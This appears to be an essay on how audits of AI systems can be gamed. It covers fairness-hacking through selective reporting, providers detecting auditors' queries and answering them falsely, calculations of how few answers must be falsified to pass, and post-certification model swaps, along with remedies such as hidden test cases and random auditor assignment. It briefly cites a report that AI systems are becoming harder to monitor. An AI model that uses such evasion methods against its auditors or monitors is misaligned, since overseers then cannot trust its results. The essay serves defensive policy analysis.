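The claim about vague criteria holds only if whoever interprets them has a motive to favour the company. The company itself does, and so does an auditor who hopes to be hired again. An inspector with no stake in the result may misread "effective", but has no reason to misread it consistently in the company's favour.

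A rule-maker can combine precise and vague criteria instead of choosing between them. Many tax systems do this by pairing detailed rules with a general rule against avoidance. A standard could similarly require recruiters to catch 80% of planted mistakes and forbid arrangements whose main purpose is to pass the test. An employer that gave recruiters extra time only on audit days would meet the 80% requirement but break the general rule. Someone would still have to interpret the general rule, and that person should not be paid by the employer.

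Even if providers can game every criterion, they may not find it worthwhile. If faking a good result costs €300,000 and improving the tool costs €100,000, most providers will improve the tool. A regulator can therefore reduce gaming by making it more expensive, even if it remains possible.

### When procedures replace results

The best-known account of audits that change little is *The Audit Society* (1997), by Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics. It describes how Britain extended auditing in the 1980s and 1990s from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management. Auditors could rarely measure the quality of this work directly, so they checked the organisations' own control systems. Organisations then arranged their work to leave records auditors could check. Power called these audits "rituals of verification", which reassure the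 public whether or not the work has improved. Scandals that exposed failed audits usually led to more auditing.

He expected audits to have one of two side effects. An organisation may keep the audit away from its real work, for example in a separate compliance office, or the audit may take over the work, as when staff spend their time on whatever gets recorded.

His evidence is mainly British cases and policy documents, and he did not compare audited organisations with similar unaudited ones. Critics say he exaggerated how far auditing had spread and how much it had changed. His account does fit the mapping of the AI Act by Buscemi and colleagues, in which 53 of 66 checks are controls. But a control is not always a ritual, since an auditor who checks an override button may find that it doesn't work.

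The American sociologist Lauren Edelman made the stronger claim that companies' compliance practices can change what the law means. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination in employment without defining it in detail. Employers responded with written policies, equal opportunity offices and internal complaint procedures. Lawyers and personnel managers promoted these as signs of compliance, and judges gradually came to accept them. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because part of the law's content comes from the organisations it regulates.

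*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to treat the existence of such structures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, without examining whether they worked. This evidence is much firmer than Power's, but it covers only disputes that ended in a written opinion, and most disputes settle earlier.

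Some procedures may deserve the credit judges give them. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) followed 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Employers that made particular staff or committees responsible for diversity later had more diverse management, while training and evaluations meant to reduce managers' bias did the least to increase diversity. So some controls deserve an auditor's trust, but identifying them took data on outcomes.

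The same process could easily happen under the AI Act. Suppose 2,000 providers decide that an override button and a warning about automation bias make oversight "effective", and no court considers the question until 2031. The judge will then hear that these measures are standard industry practice. A regulator that wants a stricter reading has good reason to publish it before the companies' reading becomes standard.

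### Choosing the data that look best

A provider can also produce real measurements and report only the good ones. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) calls this discrimination-hacking, which means selecting a model because it looks fair on a particular sample, although the result does not hold more widely. The name comes from "p-hacking", in which researchers analyse data in different ways until something looks statistically significant.

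Researchers trained four kinds of model on mortgage data from Boston and measured the gap between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions. They repeated this with ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets. The gap for logistic regression averaged 20%, about twice that of the other models. On one division, however, it was only 6.7%, while the other three models had gaps of 8.4% to 12.8%. A lender that reported only this division could present its least fair model as its fairest.

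The lender might do this by accident if it ran one test and happened to get that division. A lucky pass becomes likely when the lender runs many tests. If an unfair tool has a 10% chance of passing any single test, and the tests are independent, it has a 65% chance of passing at least one of ten.

*Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes two ways to game a fairness test. A company can calculate many fairness metrics and report only the favorable ones, or it can keep one metric and add or remove the attributes being compared. New York's fixed formula prevents most of this but leaves auditors free to choose the data.

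Generative AI gives testers more choices, including which questions to ask. In *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) tested four chatbots for hostile answers about women, using 1,000 provocative questions written by each of seven language models. Llama3-8B did worst across the full set of results but appeared to be the best on the questions written by Mistral-7B. These are small models from 2024, but providers today still have to choose which questions to use.

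They also had five models summarise identical invented résumés under names typical of different ethnic groups. A standard score for the quality of the summaries differed by no more than 0.02 between groups. But when another language model acted as the hiring manager and read Llama-2-7B's summaries, it chose white applicants for interview at a 5% higher rate than Black or Hispanic applicants. The hiring was simulated, but a provider could have reported the quality scores as proof of equal treatment.

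Black and colleagues want providers to register their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis they run. That helps only if the provider has not already tried the tests in private. In a thesis on fairness in machine learning, Simson proposes a "multiverse analysis", in which the researcher runs the reasonable combinations of design choices and examines all the results. A reader of the mortgage study would then see the 6.7% next to the 20% average. This makes a bad average much harder to hide, but it takes more computing, and somebody has to decide which choices are reasonable.

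### Deceiving the test

Fairwashing means making an unfair system look fair. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists three ways of doing it: giving fair-looking explanations for unfair decisions, presenting a biased sample as evidence, and answering the auditor's queries differently from everyone else's.

Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching adverts, is an example of the last. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) recount a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts. Meta then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam adverts it found. The regulators' searches returned fewer scam adverts, but Meta had avoided the cost of checking adverts systematically.

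AI audits are vulnerable to this when they are black-box audits, in which the auditor submits inputs and sees the outputs but cannot inspect the model. Godinot and colleagues calculated how little a provider has to falsify. If *d* is the true gap between two groups' selection rates, *ε* the largest gap allowed and *n* the number of test cases from the smaller group, the provider must change at least

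*m* = (*d* − *ε*) × *n*

answers. With 400 cases split evenly between the groups, hiding an excess of one percentage point takes two false answers.

Suppose an auditor submits 200 younger and 200 older applicants to the CV tool. The tool would shortlist 40% of the younger ones and 25% of the older ones, and the largest gap allowed is 10 points. The provider can pass by changing ten answers. To catch it, the auditor can include cases whose true results they already know, perhaps because they submitted them earlier as an ordinary customer. If there are *k* such cases, the chance of catching at least one false answer is

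1 − (1 − *q* × *m*/*N*)^*k*,

where *N* is the total number of cases and *q* is the chance that the provider fails to recognise a known case. If it never recognises one, 20 known cases give the auditor a 40% chance of catching the fraud, and 100 give a 92% chance.

Godinot and colleagues' own remedy is to hide the test in a larger set. The provider might have to answer 4,000 cases, and the auditor would retrieve 400 of the answers by a cryptographic method that hides from the provider which ones were chosen. The provider would then have to falsify roughly 100 answers instead of ten, and Godinot and colleagues prove that this makes detection more likely. The method requires little extra computation. But a provider could run a fairer model for all 4,000 cases and go back to the old one afterwards. The auditor would notice only by comparing the answers with those that ordinary customers get.

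Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, examined how much a provider can change after it has passed. They assume that the new model must give the same answers as the old one on every case the auditor saw, but may do anything elsewhere. The provider can then widen the gap between the groups by at least

(*N* − *B*) / *s*,

where *N* now stands for the number of people whose results the provider could change to widen the gap, *B* is the number of cases audited and *s* is the size of the larger group. Take 500 younger and 500 older applicants, of whom the tool selects 250 and 225. The provider could widen the gap by selecting the other 250 younger applicants and rejecting the 225 older ones, so *N* is 475. Even if the auditor chose the best possible 200 cases to check, the provider could later widen the gap by 55 percentage points without contradicting any answer in the audit.

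That is a worst case for the auditor. When Verma and colleagues tested real types of model, the gap widened by less than the formula allows. More importantly, the result depends on the provider acting after the auditor and knowing which cases the auditor used. An auditor who tests new cases after the sale removes that advantage, so the result is a stronger argument against one-off certificates than against audits in general.

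Other defences also rely on the auditor knowing something the provider does not. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) formalises how auditors can check answers against what they already know, but describes resistance to advanced manipulation as an open problem. Monitoring AI systems in use may not make up for this. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports signs from pre-release tests that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

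Most of these defences assume an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* points out that even with a cryptographic proof that the calculation is correct, the auditor may not have used the model's real answers. It proposes having several auditors test the same model over many rounds, so that honest auditors can check each new report against earlier reports.

### What happened when plants stopped choosing their auditors?

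The best evidence on auditors' honesty comes from industrial pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants must submit a yearly report from an auditor whom they hire and pay. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants over two years. About half the plants, chosen at random, got four changes:

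- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of measuring pollution.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

The other plants kept the old system and paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Taking all the readings would have cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so some auditors had probably skipped some.

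Toward the end of the trial, the researchers had engineers check readings at both groups of plants. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new arrangement cut such false reports by about 80%.

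Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the new system. So the improvement did not come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. Part of it comes from a few extreme readings, and the average effect shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap those readings. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so a plant slightly over the limit had little reason to clean up even after an honest report.

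The trial tested the changes together, so Duflo and colleagues cannot separate their effects experimentally. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The trial also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the engineers might eventually have colluded with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

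This result is mixed evidence for Power's theory. The old audits looked very much like rituals, but they became informative once the auditors' incentives changed.

### Which remedies would work for AI?

Gujarat's regulator could check its auditors more easily than AI regulators can, because the law set a numeric limit for each pollutant and two engineers could take the same measurement at the same outlet with the same equipment. If an inspector repeats an audit of human oversight and gets a different result, the first auditor may have been dishonest or may just have used another definition. Checks on auditors will therefore work much better once a standard specifies the test.

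Each remedy has its own cost and leaves some gaming possible.

| Remedy | Main cost | Gaming it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed test cases | Experts must write, label and regularly replace the cases | Avoiding the law's scope; taking extra care while the test is running |
| Random assignment and central payment | Higher fees, and time for each new auditor to learn the system | Avoiding the law's scope; lenient definitions; deceiving an honest auditor |
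| Outcome checks after sale | Long record-keeping, and harm before anyone can act | Avoiding the law's scope; choosing which outcomes to record |
| Published criteria | Companies learn exactly what to aim for | Paperwork that changes nothing; special behaviour during the test |
| Auditor liability | Insurance, higher fees and possibly fewer auditors | Anything that a careful auditor could not have found |
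| An oversight board | Permanent expert staff | Avoiding the law's scope, unless the board can examine companies without audits |

Undisclosed test cases suit AI audits because an authority can send the same cases to many providers. Companies may object that they can't prepare for a secret test, so the authority can publish the method and the threshold and keep only the individual cases secret. But a provider that runs the model itself can see every case as it arrives, so the authority needs new cases for each audit. Surprise also helps when an audit covers people. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients found the wards cleaner during inspection periods.

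Random assignment would prevent a company from shopping for a lenient auditor. Raji and colleagues found similar problems in vehicle testing, where car owners are less likely to return to a station that fails them. But AI auditing has fewer qualified firms, and three of them produced most of the first DSA reports. Understanding a large platform also takes longer than sampling emissions from a chimney. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in such cases, which saves effort but gives auditor and client time to become friendly. Providers of most high-risk systems under the AI Act assess themselves, so there is no auditor to assign.

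Outcome checks after sale respond most directly to Goodhart's law because they measure what the requirement is meant to achieve. They suit melanoma detection better than hiring, where nobody finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. For hiring, an authority could plant test applications in employers' live systems, or compare recruiters' catch rates before and after certification. It should not rely on complaints alone, because some groups complain less than others. Raji and colleagues cite research in which residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to report problems with their streets.

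Publishing criteria and results exposes lenient definitions, such as Facebook's 72 hours, but it can also give a company a favourable result to deflect criticism with. Raji and colleagues describe how the facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups under a civil liberties organisation's method, while it faced legal action over how it had obtained its photographs. They recommend a public register with at least a summary of every audit, which would make it harder for companies to show only the favourable ones.

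Liability gives auditors a reason to doubt their clients, but it may also discourage them from giving verdicts. Large audit firms already withhold DSA verdicts during investigations, possibly for fear of being wrong. A rule that held auditors liable for mistaken passes but not for refusing to judge would encourage more refusals. Losing the right to audit may be a better-targeted penalty. The US Food and Drug Administration can withdraw an auditor's accreditation if a food supplier the auditor certified is later linked to an outbreak of illness.

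An oversight board could run several of the other remedies by keeping the secret cases, assigning the auditors and repeating a sample of their work. The United States created such a board for the auditors of listed companies in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Raji and colleagues report that auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it couldn't, and that its inspections drove some weaker firms out of the market. The board keeps certain criticisms of an audit firm private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This gives firms a reason to improve, but their clients don't know about the problems during that year.

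Nearly all of these remedies fail when a company argues that its system is out of scope, because the company is then never audited. To find such cases, an authority would have to inspect some of the companies that say the law doesn't apply to them. In New York, it could start by asking the 373 employers in Wright and colleagues' sample that had posted no audit report how they rank their applicants.
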